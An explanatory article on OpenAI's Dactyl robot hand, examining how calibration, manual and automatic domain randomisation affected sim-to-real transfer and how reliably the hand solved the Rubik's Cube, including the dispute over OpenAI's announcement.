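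An error of 128.83 degrees is no better than chance, since guessing orientations at random gives an average error of about 126 degrees. Yet on simulated images this network estimated orientation more accurately than the other one. An engineer who chose between them by their scores in simulation could easily have picked this one. The simulated block trials can mislead in the same way, unless the test simulator differs from the one used in training.

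### How much did calibration contribute?

OpenAI centred most of its randomisation ranges on values it had fitted to the real hand through calibration, also known as system identification. The team recorded a few minutes of motion in which each finger curled fully inward, stretched fully outward and then swung back and forth. A program replayed the same commands in the simulator and compared the simulated and real joint angles after one second. It then adjusted the parameters one after another until the error stopped falling.

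This procedure set 264 values, including the damping, stiffness, friction and travel limits of each joint and the gain, maximum force and backlash of each motor. All of these values describe how the fingers move rather than how a fingertip grips a block. Calibration therefore brought the simulated hand closer to the real one, but randomisation still had to cover the uncertainty about contact.

The 2018 robot trials show that calibration was not enough, because the policy with a median of zero had also trained on the fitted model of the hand. The trials don't establish whether calibration was necessary, because OpenAI reported no policy trained with full randomisation around uncalibrated values. Andrychowicz and colleagues write that the centres of the ranges had to be physically reasonable, but they give no measurements to support this.

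Akkaya and colleagues produced better evidence a year later, when they corrected an error in the simulated fingers. The two outer joints of each finger share a motor. In the 2018 simulator they bent by roughly equal amounts, but on the real hand the middle joint bends before the end joint. Akkaya and colleagues added a passive tendon and pulleys to each of the four simulated fingers, then fitted the parameters again. To measure the effect, they trained one policy in the old simulator and one in the new, and ran each ten times on the real hand with a simplified Rubik's Cube with two degrees of freedom.

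The mean number of face rotations rose from 4.8 to 14.3 and the median from 5 to 15.5, while the time per rotation fell by about a fifth. The difference in means has a standard error of about 2.3, so chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain it. But the figures count turns on a simplified cube, so they don't directly measure how well the hand would solve a full one. OpenAI changed the tendon model and the fitted parameters together, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

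Calibrating the simulated hand more accurately roughly tripled the number of rotations, and it is not obvious that even a lucky choice of friction values would have achieved the same gain. The accuracy needed probably depends on the task. Peng and colleagues succeeded with little calibration and very wide ranges, but pushing a puck across a table tolerates more error than turning a block on five fingertips. Even OpenAI fitted its simulated Rubik's Cube only roughly, to give the randomisation a plausible starting point.

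### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

If the ranges are too narrow, the real hand falls outside them and the policy may fail, as with the light grip. The 2018 ranges seem to have suited one hand in one particular state. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy again in 2019, its median dropped from 13 goals to 2, probably because the hand had changed (its fingertips had more rubber, for example). The ranges also suited one particular object. OpenAI trained the block policy further on an eight-sided prism under the same randomisations, and it reached a median of 30 goals in simulation but only 5 on the robot. With a ball, the hand managed only a few turns in a row, perhaps because OpenAI had not varied how objects roll.

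Making every range very wide also slows training. Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch at four fixed widths and found that the wider the ranges, the longer the training took. They suspect that beyond some width a policy would never start to learn, because it would succeed too rarely to get useful reward. Their solution was to widen the ranges gradually and automatically. A policy that has to hold both a very slippery block and a very sticky one may also handle every block more cautiously and slowly than it needs to.

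Theory gives some support to this concern about width. Chen and colleagues define the gap as the difference in total reward between the randomised policy and the best possible policy for the real robot, and they prove upper limits on it. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tighten one of these limits to the order of

M³ log(MH)

where M is the number of candidate simulators and H the number of steps in an episode. Doubling the number of simulators makes the limit at least eight times larger, while doubling the length of the episode hardly changes it. This is a worst case rather than a forecast. It applies when the simulators differ enough for the policy to tell them apart, and when training finds the best possible policy with memory.

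The proof also assumes that one of the simulators matches the real robot exactly. A simulator that treats all bodies as rigid can't exactly match a hand with rubber fingertips, so the theorem can't explain why Dactyl worked. At most, it suggests why adding simulators that are very different from the real hand might do harm.

A compromise is to let data from the robot set the ranges. Fickinger and colleagues study a method that fits a distribution of parameters to recorded motion, instead of using one best value or a broad range chosen by hand. The more precisely the recordings determine a parameter, the narrower its range becomes. The researchers prove that with enough data the distribution converges to the true values, again assuming that the simulator can represent the real robot.

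There might be little reason to randomise if enough data could settle every parameter. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, for a standard problem in which the system follows linear equations. As data accumulate, randomisation with a well-chosen distribution and reliance on the single best estimate both improve at the best possible rate. With little data, randomisation did worse than robust control, which guards against uncertainty in the estimates and can be overly cautious. Turning a block differs greatly from that problem, because the fingers keep making and breaking contact and no setting of the parameters reproduces the real hand. For Dactyl, training on the single best estimate gave a median of zero.

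## What does automatic domain randomisation add?

For the 2018 block system, OpenAI's engineers chose the randomisation ranges themselves. They trained a policy, tried it on the hand, adjusted the ranges and trained again, which took months, according to Akkaya and colleagues. In 2019 OpenAI automated most of this work with automatic domain randomisation (ADR). Training starts in a single simulator, and a program widens each range whenever the policy performs well enough at the edge of that range.

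### How the algorithm works

Each property that can vary has a setting λ_i. For every episode, the program draws this setting at random between a lower edge φ_i^L and an upper edge φ_i^H, with all values in between equally likely. At first both edges sit at the value that OpenAI fitted to the real hand, so the range has no width and every episode takes place in the same simulator. From then on, about half of the program's runs are ordinary training. The other half test the edges:

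1. The program picks one property at random, then picks its lower or upper edge.
2. It fixes the property at exactly that edge and draws all the others from their current ranges.
3. It runs the policy and records how many goals the hand reaches in the episode, up to 50.
4. Once it has 240 results for that edge, it averages them and clears the list.
5. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the edge outwards by 0.02. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the edge inwards by 0.02. Otherwise it leaves the edge alone.

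The program tests the edges of a range separately because an average over the whole range could hide a policy's failures on the largest blocks. The other properties keep varying during a test, so a policy that once succeeded at an edge can fail there after other ranges have widened. The program then narrows the range at that edge.

For example, OpenAI computed the size of the block as x_0 e^{0.15λ}, where x_0 is the normal size. The scores below and the normal size of 55 millimetres are invented for illustration, but the step and the thresholds are OpenAI's.

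| Test of the upper edge | Average goals reached | Decision | Upper edge of λ afterwards | Largest block afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 55.00 mm |
| 1 | 24 | widen | 0.02 | 55.17 mm |
| 2 | 21 | widen | 0.04 | 55.33 mm |
| 3 | 15 | no change | 0.04 | 55.33 mm |
| 4 | 9 | narrow | 0.02 | 55.17 mm |
| 5 | 22 | widen | 0.04 | 55.33 mm |

The program tests the lower edge in the same way and keeps a separate list of results for it. Each step changes the size by only 0.3 per cent, but by the end of training the range in one of OpenAI's block experiments ran from 46 to 64 millimetres. At the published step size, reaching that range takes about 110 more steps outwards than inwards, which requires at least 26,000 test episodes for this one property. The 2018 range of 95 to 105 per cent would have covered only about 52 to 58 millimetres.

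Some of the final ranges are far wider than any reasonable uncertainty about the real hand. Gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², and the mass of the block from 23 to 179 grams. Akkaya and colleagues wanted this much variety because they suspected it would make a policy with memory learn to adjust to whichever hand it was running on.

To imitate some of the effects that the simulator lacks, Akkaya and colleagues added a small neural network with random weights, which the program redraws for every episode. The network receives the positions of the fingertips and the object and produces commands of its own, which the program mixes into the policy's:

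a = (1 − α) a_policy + α a_random

The network also applies forces and twists to the object. Its output depends on where the fingers and the object are, so the disturbance has a pattern, a little like a tendon that sticks in certain positions. ADR controls the strength of the disturbance, α, as it does the other settings. OpenAI also tried training such a network to hinder the policy, but policies trained with random networks did better in other simulations.

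### Measuring how broad the training is

ADR entropy is the average logarithm of the widths of all the ranges:

H = (1/d) Σ_i log(φ_i^H − φ_i^L)

where d is the number of settings that vary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat per dimension. A range of width 1 contributes 0, a range of width 2 contributes 0.69, and a range of width 0.5 contributes −0.69. A negative entropy therefore just means that the typical width is below 1.

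OpenAI's longest-trained ADR policy had randomisation ranges about 2.1 times as wide, on geometric average, as those of its manually randomised block policy. This ratio comes from the difference between their entropies, 0.393 for the ADR policy and −0.348 for the manual one (e^0.741 ≈ 2.1). The true ratio could be larger because −0.348 is an upper bound, which OpenAI obtained by freezing the finished policy and letting ADR adjust the ranges until they stopped changing.

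The entropy measure gives every setting equal weight. Doubling one range and halving another leaves it unchanged, even if the real hand is very sensitive to one setting and hardly affected by the other. Handa and colleagues therefore call the entropy a rough proxy. It also uses range widths in λ, which the simulator converts to physical units with a different formula for each property.

### The block on the real hand

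Akkaya and colleagues compared the policies on the block task, with ten trials each on the robot and 500 in simulation. As in 2018, they stopped a trial at 50 successes.

| Policy | Training time | ADR entropy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the robot | Median on the robot | Seconds per success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | 13.8 days | −0.348 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 | 31.7 |
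| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 67.5 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 | 29.5 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| ADR, XL | months | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| ADR, XXL | months | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 | 5.2 |

The manual policy and the large ADR policy make the fairest comparison because they had the same network, training settings and training time. On the robot, the ADR policy averaged 10.6 more successes, with a standard error of about 3.8. In simulation the manual policy did slightly better, but OpenAI ran that test on the manual ranges, which only the manual policy had trained on.

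This compares ADR with outdated manual ranges. The team had changed the hand and the simulator since 2018 but reused that year's ranges without adjusting them, and the original 2018 policy also did badly on the changed hand. In 2018, when the ranges suited the hand, manual randomisation averaged 18.8, more than the large ADR policy's 13.3. So two weeks of ADR saved the engineers from retuning the ranges, but it didn't beat well-tuned ranges.

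The ADR policies also trained on kinds of variation that the 2018 ranges did not include, such as the random network. Some of the improvement may come from those additions rather than the automatic widening.

Only the XXL policy averaged well above the 2018 result. Four of its ten trials reached the cap of 50, two others passed 40, and the other four ended at 13 or fewer. Its mean was 13.2 higher than in 2018, but the standard error of that difference was about 8.4, so ten trials per policy aren't enough to settle even this comparison. The hand had also changed between the two sets of trials.

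The policies in the table differed in more than the breadth of their training, so the table can't establish that breadth caused the better transfer. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single training run, in which the ranges widened as the policy gained practice. The XL and XXL policies differed in more ways. OpenAI trained the manual and large policies at a quarter of its usual scale, which for the block was 32 GPUs and 12,800 processor cores, and gave the two longest runs more computing power. Over several months it also changed the network, the training settings and the simulation. Whenever the network's design changed, the team trained the new network to imitate the old one to avoid starting again. To isolate the effect of breadth, OpenAI would have had to continue training a copy of the policy for just as long with its ranges frozen.

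The large ADR policy needed 4.5 seconds per success and the XXL policy only slightly more, so training on wide ranges did not make the hand slow, which had been one worry. The manual policy took 31.7 seconds, probably because the hand often got stuck.

ADR helped the vision network much less. For images, the program widened a range when at least 70 per cent of the network's estimates were close enough to the truth, and narrowed it when fewer than 30 per cent were. After about 13 hours of training, the average error on real images of the block was 5.09 degrees and 7.9 millimetres, compared with 5.19 degrees and 8.5 millimetres with ranges set by hand.

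### Does it matter that the ranges widen gradually?

ADR changes both how wide the randomisation ranges become and how they reach that width. An engineer could let ADR find the ranges, then train a new policy on the full ranges from the start. If that worked equally well, the gradual widening (a curriculum, in machine learning terms) would be unnecessary.

Akkaya and colleagues tested this in simulation. They compared the four policies they had trained from scratch at fixed widths, taken from the small, medium, large and XL policies, with a fifth for which ADR started from zero width. All five had the same training time, and the team scored each on the manual 2018 ranges. The ADR policy reached high scores much sooner than the others.

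This is good evidence that gradually widening the ranges saves computing time. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because OpenAI did not run these policies on the physical hand. A policy trained on wide, fixed ranges might do just as well on the robot if it had enough time to learn.

### ADR on a second hand

Handa and colleagues also compared ADR with manually tuned ranges on the real Allegro Hand. They tested each policy on three days, with ten trials a day and no cap on the number of successes.

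| | ADR | Manually tuned ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Mean on each day | 27.8, 26.6, 20.8 | 14.8, 11.9, 10.0 |
| Mean of all 30 trials | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| Median of all 30 trials | 17 | 10 |
| Best trial | 112 | 35 |
| Training time | 60 hours | 34 hours |

The means differ by 12.8 successes, with a standard error of about 5 if the trials are independent. A few very long runs account for part of the gap, but ADR would still average 21.4 if every trial were capped at 50 successes. The manual ranges in this comparison were tuned for the current set-up, unlike OpenAI's, so this result is better evidence than OpenAI's that ADR can beat manual tuning.

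The ADR policy trained for nearly twice as long, but this may matter little because training with manual ranges levelled off after about 32 hours. A bigger concern is that Handa and colleagues found that policies trained with identical ranges but different random starting points performed very differently on the robot. The table compares their best ADR policy with only one manually randomised policy, so luck may have contributed to the gap.

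The manually randomised policy sometimes left the cube stuck in one position, whereas the ADR policy could usually free it. But the ADR policy moved a little less smoothly and tended to close the fingers around the cube, which hid its letters from the cameras.

Handa and colleagues adapted ADR to their GPU simulator. They reserved 40 per cent of the simulated hands for testing the edges of the ranges, and narrowed a range when performance fell below 5 successes rather than 10. They also started most properties from a modest range instead of a single value. ADR then widened the multiplier for the cube's friction from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.60, so the policy had to handle almost frictionless cubes.

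ADR raised the upper limit for motor strength from 1.1 to 2.49 but left the lower limit at 0.9. Either the policy could not handle weaker motors or the team had set 0.9 as the minimum. ADR widens a range in whichever direction the policy can handle, but the real hand may differ from the simulator in another direction. For instance, a hand with worn motors would fall outside the range for motor strength.

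ADR also treats the properties as independent. It has no way to record that the policy can manage a heavy cube or a slippery one, but not a cube that is both. Handa and colleagues add that the outcome can depend on which ranges happen to widen first, and that the policy may get better at handling one property but worse at handling another. They ran ADR separately on each of their eight GPUs, partly so that training would include several combinations of extremes.

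The method is also not fully automatic. An engineer still decides which properties vary, by what formula, and how well the policy must do before a range widens. Handa and colleagues also chose a separate step size for each property, which made training more stable but took more tuning. *DexSim2Real*, a 2026 paper on guiding transfer with large pretrained models, says that Handa and colleagues' system required extensive manual tuning of the randomisation.

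### Letting a language model choose the ranges

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives part of the engineer's job to the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 first writes several reward functions as code, with instructions to favour safe and smooth movement. DrEureka trains policies with these functions in an ordinary simulator and keeps the best policy. It then varies one physical property at a time to find the lowest and highest values at which that policy still works. Given these limits, GPT-4 chooses which properties to vary and proposes a range for each, usually with a reason. For a walking robot, it chose a small range of gravity values to represent gentle slopes.

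ADR also searches for the values that a policy can handle, but it trains on the whole range it finds. DrEureka uses the range it finds as an outer limit, and GPT-4 can choose a narrower range within it. The chosen ranges then stay fixed throughout training, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation.

The team tested the method on the LEAP Hand, a low-cost robot hand with three fingers and a thumb. The task was to rotate a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds using only the joint angles, with no information about where the cube was. GPT-4 proposed 16 sets of ranges, and the team trained policies on all of them and ran those policies on the real hand.

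| Training design | Mean rotation | Mean time before a drop (at most 20 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | 3.24 radians | 20.0 s |
| DrEureka, average of all 16 sets | 4.67 radians | 16.3 s |
| DrEureka, best set | 9.39 radians | 20.0 s |

The paper's introduction says the best result was nearly 300 per cent more rotation than the human design achieved, but 9.39 is 2.9 times 3.24, or 190 per cent more. The team found the best set by trying all 16 on the robot, so the average better indicates what a single proposal would achieve. On average, the hand turned the cube further but dropped it sooner. GPT-4 had also written a new reward, so the improvement can't be credited to the ranges alone.

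Ma and colleagues tested the effect of randomisation separately from that of the reward on a four-legged robot. They kept GPT-4's reward, changed only the randomisation, and measured how fast the robot walked when the target was 2 metres per second.

| Ranges used in training | Mean speed on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Proposed by GPT-4 within the tested limits (average of 16) | 1.66 m/s |
| The full width of the tested limits | 1.43 m/s |
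| Human-designed | 1.35 m/s |
| No randomisation | 1.21 m/s |
| Drawn at random within the tested limits | 0.98 m/s |
| Proposed by GPT-4 without the tested limits | 0.09 m/s |

Without the limits tested in simulation, 15 of GPT-4's 16 proposals led to jerky, dangerous movement. With them, its narrower ranges did better than the full width of those limits. The policy trained on the full width made the robot push too hard, apparently because the friction range was so large. Ma and colleagues present this policy as a stand-in for ADR, but it trained on wide ranges from the first episode, which OpenAI had found to slow learning. The result is stronger evidence against very wide fixed ranges than against ADR, and it comes from a legged robot rather than a hand.

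### Using real data, or a more flexible distribution

ADR and DrEureka both choose their ranges without measuring how a policy performs on the robot. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes two methods that use such measurements. SimOpt adjusts the distribution until simulated movements match recorded ones. BayRn trains a policy, scores it on the real robot, and uses the scores to choose the next distribution. In the walking test by Ma and colleagues, BayRn reached 1.28 metres per second and took 20 hours, compared with 3 for DrEureka. Testing unfinished policies on a fragile hand would also risk damaging it.

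In *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025) drop ADR's assumption that the properties are independent. They replace the separate ranges with a neural network that generates whole combinations of settings. It can learn, for example, to produce heavy cubes and slippery cubes but few that are both. They reward the network for generating combinations on which the policy succeeds and for keeping them varied. In six simulated tasks and one real one, the resulting policies were more robust than those trained with simpler learned distributions.

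### What engineers use now

Several recent systems for robot hands keep ADR's gradual widening, but engineers set the final ranges in advance instead of letting the algorithm determine them. In *DextrAH-RGB* (2024), which trains a hand to grasp objects from camera images, engineers set the friction multiplier to start at exactly 1 and widen to a range of 0.3 to 1.2. Performance determines only how quickly the range widens. *ADEPT* (2026) also advances towards preset final ranges when the success rate passes a threshold.

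*LUCID* (2026) sets the width of all the adaptive ranges with a single number, the average difficulty level of its simulated robots. Each robot's level runs from 0 to 10, rising after a success and falling after a failure. This is much simpler than testing two edges for every property, but if the policy struggles with one property, all the other ranges stop widening too.

Other teams increase randomisation on a fixed schedule. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) steadily increases random forces and marker hiding between training rounds 2,000 and 12,000, regardless of how well the policy is doing. *Grasp2Twist* (2026), which trains two hands to open a jar, adds most of its randomisation after round 5,000, by which point the policy has learned to twist the lid.

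Researchers also still use fixed, manually chosen ranges. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) used such ranges to train a policy for turning a cube with a tendon-driven hand, then ran the policy on the real hand. A programming error kept the cube's mass and friction constant during training, although they were meant to vary.

Little of this recent work compares ways of setting randomisation ranges on a real hand. *DexFormer* (2026) trained a policy with ADR and ran it on several versions of the LEAP Hand, but its real-hand tests compare hands and objects. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) compared ways of exploring during training, using ADR on the same cube task as Handa and colleagues. Handa and colleagues' 2022 comparison appears to be the latest direct test of ADR against manual ranges on a real hand.

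## How well did the robot hand solve the Rubik's Cube?

A Rubik's Cube is harder to handle than a block because it has moving parts. The hand has to turn one face while holding the rest of the cube still, and a misplaced push can turn the wrong face. In October 2019 OpenAI announced that its Shadow Hand could solve the puzzle. In the tests behind the announcement, the best policy completed a full sequence of moves in two of ten trials using a cube with built-in sensors, but never did so with cameras alone.

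OpenAI started working on the Rubik's Cube in May 2017. According to the announcement by Akkaya and colleagues, a simulated hand solved it that July. The real hand took another 27 months, with the block as an intermediate step.

### Choosing the moves, tracking the cube and moving the fingers

OpenAI divided the task among three components and used reinforcement learning for only one of them, the policy that moves the fingers.

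An existing program, Kociemba's algorithm, computes a list of face turns that solves the scrambled cube. OpenAI converted this list into two kinds of subgoal. A rotation turns the top face by 90 degrees, and a flip turns the whole cube to bring a different face to the top. Akkaya and colleagues found the top face far easier to rotate than the others, so to turn the left face, for example, the hand first flips the cube until that face is on top.

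The second component reports the cube's position, orientation and the angle of each face. A vision network supplied the position and orientation, as in the camera version of the block system. OpenAI had two methods for measuring the face angles. One used a modified Giiker cube, a commercial toy that transmits its state by Bluetooth. The original registers only whole quarter turns, so the team replaced its internal parts with finer sensors, which were off by 5.9 degrees on average.

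The other method used the cameras for the face angles too. The centre sticker of a face looks the same after every quarter turn, so OpenAI cut a corner off each one to make its angle visible. The palm and fingers still hid much of the cube, so the network estimated the full angle of the top face only. For moving faces, it estimated how far each was from the nearest quarter turn, and a simple program kept count of the quarter turns. If the count was wrong, the program could correct it the next time that face was on top. On real images, the best network's average error was 13.8 degrees for the top face and 8.8 degrees for the moving faces. Some of this error may come from the reference measurements, because the team took them with the sensor-equipped cube.

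The policy receives the fingertip positions, the state of the cube and the next subgoal, but no sticker colours. During training, a program chose rotations and flips at random, without using the solver. The policy therefore learned to carry out whichever rotation or flip comes next, and has no information about whether the puzzle is nearly solved.

### The simulated cube

A real cube has 26 small pieces that hold one another in place. When one face is partly turned, the faces at right angles to it lock. But if the misalignment is small, the face often snaps back into line and the next turn can go ahead. Cube users call this tolerance "forgiveness", and it varies greatly between models.

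OpenAI modelled the cube's 26 pieces as separate rigid bodies. Each of the six centre pieces has one hinge and each of the other 20 has three, giving the cube 66 degrees of freedom. This lets the simulator represent every partly turned state as well as the 43 quintillion arrangements in which all faces are aligned. The team relied on the shapes of the pieces, friction and contact forces, and wrote no special physics for the cube. The simulated cube locked too easily when its pieces had sharp edges, so the team bevelled the edges of each 19-millimetre piece by about 1.4 millimetres, just as real cubes have rounded pieces to reduce locking.

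The policy trained for several months on 64 GPUs and 29,440 processor cores while ADR widened the randomisation ranges. It accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, roughly 130 times as much as the 2018 block policy. The team kept changing the system during training, as it had in the longest block runs, so a single run with the final settings might have needed less experience.

### One scramble, ten trials

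To measure performance, Akkaya and colleagues had the hand scramble a solved cube instead of solving a scrambled one. In each trial, the hand had to follow a fixed list of moves. This way, the team didn't have to scramble the cube correctly themselves before every trial. Scrambling is as hard for the fingers as solving, because both require the same kinds of rotations and flips. It may have been slightly easier for the vision network, which tracks a solved cube a little more easily.

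The list of 18 moves came from a random scramble produced by the software that the World Cube Association uses for competitions. Eight of the moves are half turns, which the hand performs as two rotations each, so the sequence takes 26 rotations with 17 flips in between, or 43 subgoals. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one subgoal or completed 50 subgoals (after the 43rd, it began to undo the scramble). The moves were fixed in advance, so these trials tested manipulation and tracking but not the solver.

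OpenAI set two marks, one at 22 subgoals and one at all 43. The first 22 consist of 15 rotations and seven flips.

| Policy | Source of face angles | Mean | Reached 22 | Reached 43 | The ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | Sensors | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| ADR | Sensors | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 8, 8, 8, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| ADR, XL | Sensors | 17.8 | 3 | 1 | 44, 38, 24, 17, 14, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6 |
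| ADR, XXL | Sensors | 26.8 | 6 | 2 | 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13, 5 |
| ADR, XXL | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 | 0 | 31, 25, 21, 18, 17, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

The first two policies trained for two weeks at a quarter of OpenAI's usual scale. With manual ranges, eight of the ten trials ended before the hand completed a single flip. ADR did slightly better, but the difference of 2.0 successes is less than two standard errors. The XL and XXL policies, which trained for months at a larger scale, did much better.

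The comparison between the XL and XXL policies does little to support Akkaya and colleagues' claim that transfer clearly depends on ADR entropy. The policies' entropies were 0.467 and 0.479, so the typical range was only about 1 per cent wider for the XXL policy, yet it averaged 9 more successes. The standard error of the difference in mean successes is about 6.5, so that difference may be due to chance.

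With the XXL policy and the sensors, the hand took an average of 11.8 seconds per rotation and 6.6 seconds per flip. At that pace, all 43 subgoals would take about seven minutes.

### What the success rates mean

Ten trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result, assuming the trials are independent and equally difficult.

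| XXL policy | Trials that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, 22 subgoals | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Sensors, 43 subgoals | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Cameras, 22 subgoals | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Cameras, 43 subgoals | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |

The counts also depend heavily on where the thresholds are set. Two trials with sensors ended at exactly 22 successes and another at 21, so the success rate would have been 40 per cent with a threshold of 23 and 70 per cent with a threshold of 21. One trial ended at 42, when the hand failed on the last quarter turn.

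The hand averaged 14 more successes per trial with sensors than with cameras, with a standard error of about 6 for the difference. This is fairly good evidence that the camera-based face angles made the system worse. Five of the ten camera trials ended after three or four successes. In four of them, the hand failed at the first rotation after the first flip, which suggests a specific problem with tracking the faces, although the scores alone can't confirm it.

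Using the same scramble every time also makes the failures harder to interpret. Five of the eight failures in trials with sensors occurred between the 20th and 25th subgoals. That may be chance, or this part of the sequence may be unusually hard. Trials with different scrambles could have shown which.

Akkaya and colleagues announced that the robot solves the cube 60 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of the time for a "maximally difficult" scramble. Both figures come from the same ten trials, and the 60 per cent is the share of trials that reached the halfway mark. OpenAI reasoned that a hand that can complete 15 rotations of a scramble can also solve a cube that needs only 15.

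Fewer than one in 2,500 arrangements of the cube can be solved in 15 rotations or fewer. There are 12 possible rotations at each step (six faces, two directions), so sequences of up to 15 rotations can produce at most about 1.7 × 10^16 of the cube's roughly 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements. By the same calculation, at least 94 per cent of arrangements need 18 or more rotations. In OpenAI's sequence, the 18th rotation was the 28th subgoal, and only three of the ten trials got that far. The trials therefore suggest a success rate of around 20 to 30 per cent for an ordinary scrambled cube, though the small sample makes this estimate uncertain.

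The full test was not maximally difficult either. No cube needs more than 26 quarter turns to solve, and the test sequence contained 26. But Akkaya and colleagues note that only about three arrangements need that many, and a random scramble is extremely unlikely to produce one of them. The test scramble therefore almost certainly had a shorter solution. The scramble was 18 moves long, close to the 20 or so of a typical competition scramble.

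### How reliable each step has to be

If every subgoal succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing all 43 is

P = p^43

If each of the 43 subgoals has the same independent probability p of success, a 20 per cent success rate on the full sequence corresponds to p = 0.2^(1/43), or about 96.3 per cent. At that rate, the hand failed at roughly one subgoal in 27. To complete the sequence 99 per cent of the time, it would need a p of about 99.98 per cent, or one failure in about 4,300 subgoals, which is a failure rate about 160 times lower.

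Assuming that the hand was equally likely to reach every subgoal is a simplification, but it fits the sensor trials reasonably well. The hand reached 268 subgoals and failed at eight, a success rate of 97.1 per cent. At a constant rate, 52 per cent of trials would reach the halfway mark and 28 per cent would finish. In the actual trials, 60 per cent reached halfway and 20 per cent finished.

The calculation also assumes that one failure ends the attempt, but the hand could recover from some mistakes. Akkaya and colleagues observed that it sometimes turned the wrong face and then turned it back. It could also change its grip after getting stuck. A drop ended the trial, though OpenAI points out in the announcement that somebody could put the cube back in the hand and let it continue, which would make a complete solution more likely.

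More recent work shows how much recovering from errors can help. In September 2026 *FINGR* reported that a robot hand on an arm had solved all ten scrambled 2×2×2 cubes it was given, in 137 seconds on average. The hand completed 181 of 185 planned turns (97.8 per cent), which is close to the reliability of OpenAI's hand. At that rate, with an average of 18.5 turns per cube, about two-thirds of the attempts would have succeeded without recovery. But the system checked the cube after each sequence of turns, straightened it if necessary and computed new moves. It could also put the cube on a table and pick it up again, which it did in nine of the ten solutions.

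This was a different and in some ways easier task. A 2×2×2 cube has fewer pieces, tags on the surface helped the cameras track it, and the thumb and middle finger kept a fixed grip during each turn. The policy also learned from human demonstrations on the real hand, with no reinforcement learning in simulation. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 per cent.

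### The dispute over "solving"

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI posted that it had trained an AI system to solve the cube with a human-like robot hand (quoted in Normcore Tech's *I spent $1 billion and all I got was a Rubik's cube*, 2019). Several news outlets covered the work the same day because OpenAI had shared it with journalists in advance, according to Liang and Kurenkov's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*. The Washington Post wrote in its headline that the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its Own – Just Like A Human" (quoted by The Next Web).

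Four days after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it misleading. According to *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019), he objected that the hand used an existing algorithm to solve the puzzle, that it usually failed on the hardest cubes, that the team had modified both the hand and the cube, and that the skill had not been extended to other objects. Marcus called the work impressive but thought that "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning" would have been a better title. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of bad-faith criticism. Others defended the work, arguing that OpenAI had disclosed the algorithm and that the achievement was manipulating the cube.

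The defenders are right that OpenAI disclosed the solver. Akkaya and colleagues write in the paper that the key problem is sensing and control, and that existing software easily finds the moves. OpenAI also named Kociemba's algorithm in the announcement, but opened it by crediting "a pair of neural networks" with learning to solve the cube. Readers who stopped there could easily have thought that the networks chose the moves, which neither does. Marcus's title would have avoided this misunderstanding.

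The use of a solver is a weak reason to criticize the research, because learning to choose the moves would not have made the fingers any more capable. Later systems also use a separate solver, including *FINGR* and the four-legged robot in *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot* (2026), which solved a very large cube three times using its legs. Machines built only for this puzzle are far faster than any hand. Mitsubishi Electric's robot set a record of 0.081 seconds, according to Qué!'s *Un robot resuelve el cubo Rubik en 0,081 segundos* (2026), and the strength of the toy now limits its speed.

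Marcus's criticism about the sensors was stronger. The paper states clearly which trials used the sensor-equipped cube, but the announcement gives the 60 and 20 per cent success rates without mentioning that both depended on it. Although the announcement includes the sensors in a list of prototypes, that list ends with a regular cube tracked by vision, and a footnote says this cube was modified only by cutting its stickers. A reader could reasonably conclude that the success rates came from the regular cube.

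Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics team, replied that the company had weaker results without the sensors and that vision was the limiting factor. When Marcus wrote that the success rate for a full solution without sensors was zero, Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." In the published trials, the camera version completed the sequence in none of ten attempts, which supports Marcus. Zaremba may have been thinking of the two trials that passed the halfway mark. Ten failures can't show that the true rate is zero, because the confidence interval extends to 31 per cent.

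The changes to the hand matter less. According to the paper, OpenAI moved the wiring of the fingertip lights inside the fingers, added rubber to improve the grip and strengthened the tendon system so that the hand would break less often. The lights are a more important limitation, because they meant the hand still had to operate inside its cage.

OpenAI's announcement gives both success rates near the top and again under the heading "Challenges", but it presents the rate for unusually easy cubes as the general one and the rate for an ordinary scramble as the worst case. Some coverage made the hand look worse than the scores support by reporting that it dropped the cube in eight of ten trials. A trial could also end because the hand ran out of time, and the published scores don't distinguish the two.

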